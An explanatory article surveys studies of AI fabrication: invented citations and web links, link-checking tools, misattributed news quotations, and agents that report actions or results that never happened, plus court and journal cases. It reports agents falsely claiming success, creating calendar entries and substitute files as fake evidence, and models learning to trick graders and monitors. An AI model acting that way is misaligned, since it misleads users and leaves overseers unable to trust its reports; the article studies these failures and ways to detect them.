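Exact identifiers are suspect even when they work. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers accepted by a leading AI conference and found that 29 had working links to unrelated papers. Models also invent web addresses.

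The evidence for distrusting complete records is less direct, because neither reference study compared requests for full and partial records. But Topaz and colleagues accepted author lists shortened with "et al.", so a model that gave only the first author and "et al." would have avoided the most common error in its verifiable references.

| Sign | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or recent subject | GPT-4o fabricated 28–29% of citations on less familiar mental disorders and 6% on major depression. All ten of Naser's models did worse on recent papers. | A familiar name can also lead to an invention, as in the Karpathy example. |
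| Exact identifier | In Topaz and colleagues' study, 12.0% of responses named a real paper but gave no identifier that led to it. | A working identifier may lead to an unrelated paper. |
| Small model | Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4% of its references. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48% of the packages it named in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. | Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer package names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 3.6% and 4.1%. |
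| Demand for a complete record | Nearly half of the verifiable references had a wrong author list, usually after a correct first author. | No direct comparison with requests for less detail. |

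## Does web search stop a model from inventing links?

A search tool gives a chatbot real addresses to copy. The tool returns a list of pages, the software adds their text and addresses to the model's input, and the model writes an answer that cites them. If the system could cite only pages from that list, it could not invent a link. Commercial chatbots don't seem to have had this restriction in the tests so far. Their models could still write an address by predicting what it should look like, as they would without search.

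### Fake addresses for famous stories

ChatGPT could already browse the web in June 2024, when Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, tested its links. For *ChatGPT is hallucinating fake links to its news partners’ biggest investigations*, Deck (2024) asked it to find major investigations by publishers that had licensing deals with OpenAI. ChatGPT invented addresses for stories from all ten publishers he names, including two Pulitzer Prize winners.

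ChatGPT once correctly said that The Atlantic had revealed the use of pirated novels to train AI models, but gave the wrong address for the article. The address had the right site section, year and month, followed by plausible keywords and an article number. However, it had "dataset" where one of the real addresses has "database", and the number was 675324 instead of 675363. This is the kind of error to expect from a model that has learned a site's format but not the details of a particular page.

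Some of ChatGPT's links appeared in parentheses next to the name of the site, a format OpenAI had introduced for browsing. Deck found these much more accurate than the other links in its answers. Links were most likely to break when he asked for the original report of a story, or for a link to an article ChatGPT had already identified and summarised. OpenAI would not explain how it produced either kind. The most likely explanation is that the links in parentheses usually came from search results, while the model predicted many of the others. Models without browsing also gave Deck invented links. He gives no error rate and says his test was not a full audit.

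An invented login page is more dangerous than a broken link to a news story, because a criminal can register the address. For *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The questions were ordinary, such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft doesn't say whether the models could search the web.

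Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different addresses on 97 domains (the part of an address that someone can register). The right brand owned 64 of them. Another 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. The models did worse on credit unions and regional banks than on global companies, which Netcraft attributes to the smaller institutions appearing less often in training data.

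Netcraft's figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so they don't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gave the right domain nine times and a wrong one once, half of the domains would be wrong but only a tenth of the answers would be. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) applies the 34% to the 131 addresses, as Netcraft's own introduction does, although the breakdown is of the 97 domains. Netcraft also sells protection against fake sites, but its test does show that models can suggest login pages on domains that anyone could buy.

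### Invented or just dead?

Neither test separates invented addresses from real pages that have since disappeared. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, cite a Pew Research Center finding that 25% of web pages from 2013 to 2023 are no longer accessible. They used two steps to separate dead links from invented ones.

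1. A program requests the page. If the site returns an error or the connection fails, the link is "non-resolving", which means that it doesn't work. The researchers made an exception for error 403, "forbidden", because many sites send it to automated visitors even when the page exists.
2. If the link doesn't work, the program looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A link with a saved copy is "stale", since the page once existed. A link without one is "hallucinated".

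Rao and colleagues applied this to answers that other researchers had collected by giving ten systems 100 research questions in Chinese and English. Eight were models with a search tool, and two were "deep research" agents, which search and read repeatedly before writing a long report.

| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
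| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

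Search seems to help a great deal. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier test on medical questions by Wu and colleagues, in which models without web access gave valid addresses only 40–70% of the time. The two studies used different questions and models, so comparing their figures gives only a rough idea of how much search helps. Wu and colleagues also concluded that models with search avoid invented addresses, which the table contradicts.

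The four OpenAI models with a search tool produced about 110 non-working links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. A model that copies addresses from search results should occasionally link to a page that has since been deleted, as the Claude models apparently did. Rao and colleagues therefore suspect that these OpenAI models were not taking their addresses from the search results, but they could not inspect the systems to confirm it.

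Rao and colleagues analysed only ten of the 23 systems in the collection. They excluded three of the others for hallucination rates of 100%, which suggested that no real search had taken place. If that is right, the range of 3.0% to 13.3% applies only to systems whose search was working.

### Does more searching make it worse?

Rao and colleagues report that the two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with search. But Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, so the combined rate mostly reflects that one product.

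Comparing each company's agent with its own models that use search is more informative. Google's agent invented links almost three times as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search, while OpenAI's agent invented them less often than any of the four OpenAI models with search. So deep research doesn't necessarily increase the rate of invention. Rao and colleagues suggest that Google's agent may blend the patterns of several addresses it has retrieved, and that OpenAI's may be limited to pages it has visited. Both explanations are guesses, because the companies don't publish how these systems work.

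The difference is larger for a reader because some reports contain many more links than others. Google's agent gave the most links, about 113 per question, but about 15 of those in a typical report would be invented. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, of which one or two would be invented. Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary search gave about 16, usually with one invented link or none.

### How far to trust the rates

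Rao and colleagues describe their hallucination rates as a lower bound, meaning the true rates should be at least as high. But their method can also make the rates too high, because it counts a real page's address as hallucinated if the page disappears before the Wayback Machine saves a copy.

The paper is inconsistent about how missing archive copies affect its results. According to a footnote, they inflate the number of hallucinated links, yet the same footnote lists this among the reasons for calling the rates a lower bound. The main text says that gaps in the archive can make an invented address look stale. The effect is the reverse, because an address counts as stale only if the archive has a copy.

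Other errors do make the rates too low. Some sites redirect a bad address to another page instead of returning an error. The invented Atlantic address in Deck's test, for example, led to a different technology story from the same month, so Rao and colleagues' method would not count it as broken.

The exception for error 403 could hide more invented links. The researchers used a real browser to open 600 of the links that their program couldn't classify, and concluded that 89% were not dead. But only 32% of the 600 showed the actual page. Another 57% showed a paywall, a block on automated visitors or a similar barrier. A barrier proves that the site is running, but not that the article exists, since a publisher's site may show the same barrier for an invented address.

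The rates are therefore estimates that could be too high or too low, and some come from small samples. For GPT-4.1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 7.7%, so its position in the table means little. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to the products on sale in October 2026.

### Medicine, theology and business

A second part of the study used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 supplied 168,021 links, and 8.2% of them didn't work. The table gives the share of non-working links in five of the fields.

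| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Healthcare and medicine | 17.4% | 5.3% | 7.1% | 10.8% |
| Psychology | 14.7% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 10.2% |
| Engineering and technology | 6.0% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Business | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |

Theology had the highest overall rate and business the lowest, but the choice of model often mattered more than the field. Claude's rates ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine, where its rate was more than three times Gemini's.

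These figures include stale links as well as hallucinated ones, so they don't show where models invent most and may be very weak evidence about invention in general. According to the paper's appendix, Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the data returned by each company's search tool, not from the text of the answers. A model has little opportunity to invent an address in a list of search results, so the differences between fields may mostly reflect how often pages move or disappear. The researchers note that medical pages change frequently as guidelines are updated and that healthcare organisations often rebuild their sites.

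GPT-5.1's rates also depend on how the researchers treated Reddit links, which made up 18% of its links. Reddit blocks rapid automated checks, and the researchers counted all Reddit links as working because the ones they checked by hand worked. Without Reddit, GPT-5.1's overall rate rises from 8.5% to 10.4%.

### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into a free tool called urlhealth, which is only 83 lines of code and doesn't use a language model. It sorts links into four groups:

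- live, if the site returns the page normally
- dead, if the site reports that the page doesn't exist (error 404) but the archive has a copy
- likely hallucinated, if the site returns a 404 error and the archive has no copy
- unknown, for every other error or failed connection.

They then gave the tool to the three newer models and asked 435 of the expert questions. Claude and GPT-5.1 could search and check links while preparing an answer. Gemini had to write its answer before checking the links, because Google's system didn't allow the search and link-checking tools to be used together. When the tool flagged a link, the model could replace it and check the new one.

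| Model | Non-working links without the tool | Non-working links with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The first two columns count only dead and likely hallucinated links. The last column is a share of all links the model proposed during the test, including any it later replaced.

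This is a large improvement for a very simple tool, but the model has to act on the results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the checker and then proposed the flagged addresses again. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, 48 hallucinated links remained, and 7.5% of the links in its final answers didn't work. A program that automatically deleted flagged links would not depend on the model to remove them.

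The unknown links may include more broken ones than the tool left in its "dead" and "likely hallucinated" groups. In the browser test, between 8.5% and 13.5% of each model's unknown links were dead. If the same was true here, another 1.4% to 2.2% of the links didn't work. Some of the blocked pages may not exist either.

GPT-5.1's starting rate is also puzzling. In the main study, 8.5% of its links didn't work, counting other errors as well as 404s. On this smaller set of questions, 16.0% didn't work before correction, even under a narrower definition. Rao and colleagues don't explain the difference. GPT-5.1 also proposed about 11 links per question with the tool, compared with 46 in the main study. Some of the improvement may therefore come from supplying fewer links, or from a difference in which links the researchers counted, so the 26-fold reduction they report is less certain than it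 looks.

Preventing invented links would be better than repairing them. Rao and colleagues propose allowing systems to cite only pages they have visited. OpenAI's WebGPT, a research system from 2021, collected its references this way, so it could not invent an address.

Neither remedy ensures that the linked page supports the claim. A model could replace a broken link with any working page on the same subject, and that would count as a success in the self-correction test.

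### When the link works but the source doesn't support the claim

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants use sources when they answer questions about the news. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own sources where possible. Journalists then compared 2,709 answers with the sources cited.

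They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31%. These included claims that the cited page didn't support, answers with no source, and false or unverifiable claims about sources. Significant accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information, affected 20%.

| Assistant | Significant sourcing problem | Significant problem of any kind |
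|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 36% |
| Copilot | 15% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 30% |

Gemini raised the average considerably. The other three assistants together had significant sourcing problems in about 18% of answers. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often credited a broadcaster with phrases such as "according to" while linking to another source or to nothing. The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have encouraged this, so Gemini's rate of sourcing problems could be lower for ordinary questions. However, Gemini was no less accurate than the others. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers, so good sourcing is not a dependable sign of an accurate answer.

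Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all produced some links to pages that didn't exist, although the study gives no total. Some pointed to the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that readers who followed one would think it had quietly removed a story on a controversial subject.

Far more of the examples involve real pages. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave a list of "Key Quotes" with links to BBC articles. One quotation changed the union leader's words from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions". Another was attributed to the city council, but the EBU and BBC evaluators could not find it in the cited article or anywhere else. Both links would have passed an existence check. Finding the false quotations requires a support check, in which somebody opens the page and looks for the claim. Of the 1,053 answers in the study that contained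 direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them.

The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references of this kind "ceremonial citations", because they suggest careful research but don't support the claims attached to them. They could arise when the model writes a claim from memory and then attaches a page on the same subject. Rao and colleagues cite a study by Wallat and colleagues (2024) which found that up to 57% of citations in answers based on retrieval were added this way. Such a page may still support the claim, even though the model didn't get the claim from it.

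The journalists were not neutral judges, because they assessed how assistants had used their own employers' work, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over that use. Some categories, such as whether an answer gives enough context, also depend on opinion, though the missing pages and altered quotations do not. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in the middle of 2025, which suggests that the assistants improved. The study tested versions that are now old, such as GPT-4o in ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash in Gemini.

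For OpenAI's deep research agent, unsupported claims seem to be a much more common problem than invented links. Rao and colleagues found that 3.5% of the agent's links were hallucinated. On the benchmark that supplied the answers for their analysis, the same agent had earlier scored 78% for citation accuracy, which implies that about 22% of its citations failed to support the claim. Claude with search scored 94%. These accuracy scores rest on the assumption that the cited pages could be opened, so they are not directly comparable with the link rates.

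Search may also make chatbots less likely to decline a question. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that chatbots declined 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to the EBU and BBC. NewsGuard linked the change to chatbots gaining live web search and said that it had led to more false information in the answers. In the broadcasters' own test, chatbots declined only 17 of 3,113 questions. A search nearly always returns something, and a chatbot can write a confident answer from pages that don't contain the information the user wants.

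A model can also repeat false information from a real web page. Netcraft reported that when someone asked Perplexity where to log in to Wells Fargo, the top link was a working page that scammers had built to imitate the bank's site. Such a link passes a check that the page exists, and if the page contains the false claim, it also passes a check that the page supports what the model said. The reader therefore also has to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

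## Why do AI systems report events and actions that never happened?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a database or an email program. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. After one or more requests, the model writes a message telling the user what happened.

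The software can keep an accurate log of the requests and results, but the model generates the final message like any other text, and nothing in the process forces the message to match the log. The model generates alerts the same way. Suppose a company has an assistant check its overnight backups and report any failures, and one morning the backup log arrives empty. The model still has to write something. It has learned from a great many status reports that give a time, a server and a result, and probably from very few that say the log was blank, so it may report a successful or failed backup that isn't in any log.

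Training can strengthen this tendency. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that models may learn to trick fallible graders during reinforcement learning, because succeeding earns a high reward. A grader that reads "all tests passed" and doesn't check will reward the claim whether or not the model ran any tests. As with guessed facts, an honest "I couldn't run the tests" may get a lower reward. According to OpenAI, its earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, or made up prior experiences.

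OpenAI calls this "deception", which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The definition doesn't require intent to mislead, and much of what it covers is gap-filling.

### Questions about a missing picture

One way to study gap-filling is to remove something the model needs and see whether it answers anyway. OpenAI deleted all the images from questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about charts in scientific papers. According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 system card reports two similar tests.

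| Test | o3, misleading responses | GPT-5 with reasoning, misleading responses |
|---|---|---|
| Images deleted from the questions | 87% | 9% |
| Web-browsing tools broken | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle in the way | 47% | 17% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the same kinds of problem. It disabled tools, removed important content from requests and set coding tasks the model could not complete, then rewarded the model for admitting it couldn't do the work. GPT-5 improved much less on AbstentionBench, a test by other researchers that includes many kinds of unanswerable question. It recognised 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. The training seems to have taught GPT-5 to spot these kinds of gap better than gaps in general.

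OpenAI also used a monitoring model to read the reasoning behind answers in a large sample of conversations representative of real use. It flagged misrepresentation in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. These figures cover several kinds of misrepresentation, including deliberately leaving out citations that the instructions required, so the rate of invented actions must be lower. On an internal test set, about 19% of the monitor's flags were wrong, and that share would be higher in ordinary conversations if misrepresentation is rarer there.

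Missing images remained a problem in 2026. *MIRAGE* (Asadi et al., 2026) tested models on image questions in 20 categories, including medical ones, with the images removed. In at least one version of the test, most models answered confidently 90–100% of the time. The researchers call this a "mirage" because the model describes a picture that nobody supplied and bases the rest of the conversation on it, whereas an ordinary hallucination adds a false detail to a real picture. They warn that a failed upload could have the same effect. The questions differ from OpenAI's, so the results don't show that models have become worse since GPT-5.

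Checking whether an answer is right won't reliably detect a mirage. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that answers given without an image are often correct. A guess based on a typical chest X-ray will be right for many patients, so a hospital would need to check separately that the X-ray reached the model.

More recent system cards measure false claims of completed work directly. OpenAI repeated the GPT-5 deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models doing coding tasks falsely claimed that they had completed an action, had access to a tool, had run a check or were still working in the background. In another test, OpenAI made the search tool unavailable for tasks that would normally need it and counted the final messages that didn't acknowledge this. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented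 its coding work four times as often as Astra, and failed the search test ten times as often.

A ratio doesn't show how often either model misleads users. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke false claims, and ran both tests without the instructions it normally uses to prevent such claims. Outsiders may also find the card's results hard to assess. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that the card gave "barely any details" about a separate hallucination benchmark and omitted even the number of test items.

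A simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI is closer to normal use. A monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour in 13.6% of Astra's responses and 19.5% of Sol's. A typical example, according to OpenAI, is claiming more success than the model achieved, but the flags also cover other behaviour.

### Failures that look like success

Tools can also fail without returning an error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared these silent failures with failures that return an error. They asked a model for information from fictional company systems, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiment) had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. Nothing else in the conversation contained the answer, so the model should have reported that the lookup had failed.

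The model gave dishonest replies to 14.1% of 688 queries when instructed to base its answer on the tool's result. Nearly all of these replies presented a value that the result couldn't support. The rest gave a false reason for withholding the value, such as claiming that the assistant couldn't access account balances. The rate of dishonest replies depended mostly on how the tool failed.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies |
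|---|---|
| "OK", with the value redacted | 45.3% |
| "OK", with the value corrupted | 23.3% |
| "OK", with outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the field needed | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout error | 0.0% |

The researchers used equal numbers of each kind of failure, so the 14.1% average does not estimate how often this happens in practice. They also counted replies that only passed on the damaged value. "The current balance is #Zx!!" is a bad answer but would fool far fewer people than an invented balance of $4,182.30.

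The zeros in the last two rows don't carry over to longer tasks. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that required several steps with real files and databases, and made a tool fail partway through. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer in 45.6%, a wrong or unsupported one in 17.3%, and an honest report of failure or no result in 37.1%. Even when the operating system refused access to a file and returned a clear error, 15.3% of runs ended in a fabrication. The difference may arise because a longer task gives the agent more material to build an answer from. The choice of models may also matter.

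Incomplete data led to fabrication most often, in 38.3% of runs. In one example, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them correctly but reported the sum, $32,000, as "total revenue across all rows", though it had no evidence that these were all the rows. The true total was $48,750.

This also explains why cut-off results were so harmful here but caused few errors in Sethi and colleagues' study. Their tool cut the result off before the requested value, which left an obvious gap, whereas half a sales table still gives a plausible total.

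Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a failed call were less likely to invent an answer, contrary to what one might expect. When a fault was permanent, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. This doesn't prove that retrying makes agents more honest, because an obvious error prompts both a retry and an honest report. A better-controlled experiment kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit statement that the data was unavailable.

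When the researchers stopped the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Adding an instruction never to invent a value reduced it to 13.7%, but didn't help with incomplete data. An agent can't apply that instruction to missing rows it hasn't detected.

More capable agents did not always fabricate less often when they failed. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar success rates, 67.6% and 62.9%, but about half of Haiku's unsuccessful runs ended in a fabrication, compared with about one in six of DeepSeek's.

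### A booking page the agent never saw

A false report can lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was handling a flight reservation through a web browser. To see a page, the agent had to take a snapshot of it. The agent clicked a link, waited, and announced that it could see the reservation details, but it had not taken a snapshot.

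The agent then created two real Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was complete. The evaluators noticed the problem by comparing the agent's messages with the record of its tool calls. A traveller who checked only the calendar would have found two normal-looking entries that seemed to confirm the booking, although the agent had written them itself.

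In another test from the same evaluation, an agent sent an email saying a handbook was attached, but the tool call contained no attachment. A second language model, checking the run against a list of requirements, identified the omission.

Agents can also create evidence of work they haven't done. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and files that couldn't be downloaded. The agents often guessed, simulated a result or switched to another source without telling the user. Several created a local file themselves, so someone who checked only whether the file existed could conclude that the download had worked.

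Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for a claim of completion that the system's actual state contradicts. The study tested agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps in which a database shows what the agent changed. Agents designed to signal explicitly when they have finished falsely claimed success in 75.8% of the tasks they failed.

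Language models asked to judge these runs did little better than chance, with a best AUROC of 0.54. The judges took some agents' long, complicated sequences of actions as a sign of success, even though those agents had only read information and changed nothing. A classifier that used the sequence of calls to the apps' software reached 0.95 on tasks it had not seen in training. The judge in the handbook case had an easier job because it had a specific requirement to check. It is much better to ask a checker whether a call includes an attachment than whether the agent succeeded.

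### Tying each claim to a record

The remedy is to accept a reported action or event only if there is a record of it that the model did not write. The software that runs the tools can log every call with its time and result. Outside systems also produce records, such as the ID a mail server assigns to a message.

A company could apply this to an agent's final report in four steps.

1. The model lists each action or event separately and names the log entry that supports it.
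2. A program finds the entry and checks that it concerns the right action, object and time, and shows the claimed result.
3. The program copies times, totals and reference numbers from the entry, so the model has no chance to change them.
4. If there is no matching entry, the report marks the action as "not done" or the event as "not confirmed".

The right record depends on the claim.

| Claim | Record to require | What could still be wrong |
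|---|---|---|
| All the tests passed | The test command, the number of tests it ran and its exit code, a number that shows whether a program finished successfully | The tests may not cover the fault |
| I emailed the handbook | The mail server's message ID and a list of attachments | The attachment may be an old version |
| Your flight is booked | A confirmation from the airline's system | The booking may be for the wrong date |
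| Last night's backup failed | A log entry for that server and time | The log may be faulty |

An empty backup log should produce a "no data" warning, because the log doesn't show whether the backup failed or succeeded.

Kaynar and colleagues tested a version of this idea. Their program compared the main values in an agent's answer with everything its tools had returned, and sent the answer back if none of the values appeared there. It also recalculated simple totals and averages. A separate language model checked whether the answer addressed the question, and gave advice during the task after an error appeared. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

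The improvement can't be attributed to the record check alone, because the advice came from a stronger model than any of the agents. But just asking that model whether an answer was fabricated worked badly. In an early version that did this, 39 of the model's 118 rejections were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones.

Changing the agent's instructions is easier. Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin its reply with a line marking the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" if the tool had returned no usable value. Dishonest replies fell from 97 of the 688 (14.1%) to 6. When the instructions told the model to verify the result but gave it no named way to report failure, the rate was 4.5% or 6.5%. Part of the problem therefore seems to be that agents are told to answer but not what to do when they can't. The researchers examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks,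 the software kits developers use to build agents, and none covered tool failure.

Every tool call in that experiment failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have had a perfect score. The experiment therefore didn't measure how often the extra line would make a model reject good data. The model writes the status line itself, so an "OK" may be wrong.

A more promising approach, which the researchers suggest for future work, is to have software check each result before the model sees it and turn silent failures, such as a blank or redacted required value, into explicit errors. Judging by their figures, this would probably help, though they haven't tested it.

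### What the record will miss

Most of these checks miss incomplete data. With Kaynar and colleagues' full system, fabrication on incomplete data fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor acted only after an error, and it never stepped in during 224 of the 324 runs with incomplete data. Recalculating the false revenue total would not have exposed it either, because the program would have added up the same half of the table. A tool that reports how many rows it should have returned would help, if that count is right.

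Another weakness is that their program rejected an answer only if none of its main values appeared in the tool results, so an answer with one real figure and one invented one could pass. Requiring every value to appear would catch more inventions but also reject legitimate calculations that the program couldn't reproduce.

A record is weak evidence if the agent can create or edit it, as with the calendar entries and substitute files. For a booking, the useful record is the one in the airline's system.

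A report of "not done" can also be wrong if a confirmation arrives late or the logging fails. That mistake is usually safe unless the agent responds by repeating the action. Before the agent resends a payment, somebody should check with the bank that the first attempt didn't go through.

Some claims can't be fully checked against a log. If an agent says that it read all 40 pages of a contract, a log can show that the software supplied every page, but not that the agent's summary took account of page 31.

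A check that starts from the agent's claims will miss any event the agent didn't mention. For example, an assistant that invents no backup failures may still overlook a real one. An alert about a failed backup is simple enough for the backup software to send directly, and the language model can help the reader work out how to respond.

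## Why do people miss fabrications they are supposed to catch?

In May 2026, Judge Jerry Edwards Jr of Louisiana fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The lawyer had used Claude to write a motion in a personal injury case, and the judge found that seven quotations in it were either misrepresented or absent from the rulings they were attributed to. A law clerk had already caught other invented quotations in a first draft, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

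The clerk's check worked, at least in part, but then nobody checked the corrected version. The clerk may have missed the seven quotations in the first draft, or Claude may have added them while making its corrections. Either way, somebody needed to look up every quotation again. A model asked to correct an invented quotation may guess again unless it has the ruling to copy from.

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case of this kind, made a similar mistake in 2023. They had cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when their opponents and the judge questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies, but ChatGPT had generated those too, and they contained more false citations.

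### Two thousand court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material.

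It is less clear whether the problem is still growing. Legal Reader (2026) reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. But the database has grown at almost the same pace since the end of 2025.

| Date | Cases listed worldwide | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | |
| 29 May 2026 | 1,502 | 5.2 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

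The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which says courts wrote about 90% of those decisions in 2025, or fewer than two a day on average. The pace therefore seems to have risen steeply by early 2026 and then levelled off, which is how six months of 2026 could produce more cases than all of 2025. However, the pace also depends on how quickly Charlotin and his contributors find and enter decisions, so the number of false filings may still be rising.

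The legal website LawDistrict sorted 3,609 errors from such cases by type, as Legal Reader reports.

| Error | Share | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | 53% | Search for the case |
| The case is real but the filing misdescribes it | 26% | Read the decision |
| The quotation is false | 20% | Look for the words in the decision |

Checking only that a case exists would therefore miss nearly half of these errors. The share is probably higher among errors that nobody has caught, because a nonexistent case is the easiest of the three kinds of error to detect. A judge can discover it by looking up the citation, but someone has to read a misdescribed case to notice the problem.

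The database can't show how many fabrications courts miss, because it includes a false citation only after someone has noticed it and a court has written about it. It is also weak evidence about lawyers alone, because in 60% of the US cases the person responsible was representing themselves, often with no colleague to check the filing and no subscription to a legal database.

### Papers that passed peer review

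Reviewers and editors have missed fabricated references in scientific papers. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter to the medical journal The Lancet, reports an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. The audit looked for references whose titles match no existing publication. It found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

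According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, a tenfold increase overall. The widely reported twelvefold increase is in the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

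The audit probably missed some fabrications. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the papers contained 126 million references, but the researchers tried to verify only 97.1 million, using PubMed identifiers. They could have missed an invented reference that had no identifier. Fabricated references increased most sharply from the middle of 2024, when AI writing tools were spreading. This makes AI a likely cause, though Topaz and colleagues note that fabricated references can also come from deliberate misconduct or from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale.

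Computer science conferences have a higher rate. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences. On average, 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one invalid reference, compared with 1.61% in 2025. Some of the references counted as invalid were real papers cited under the wrong title.

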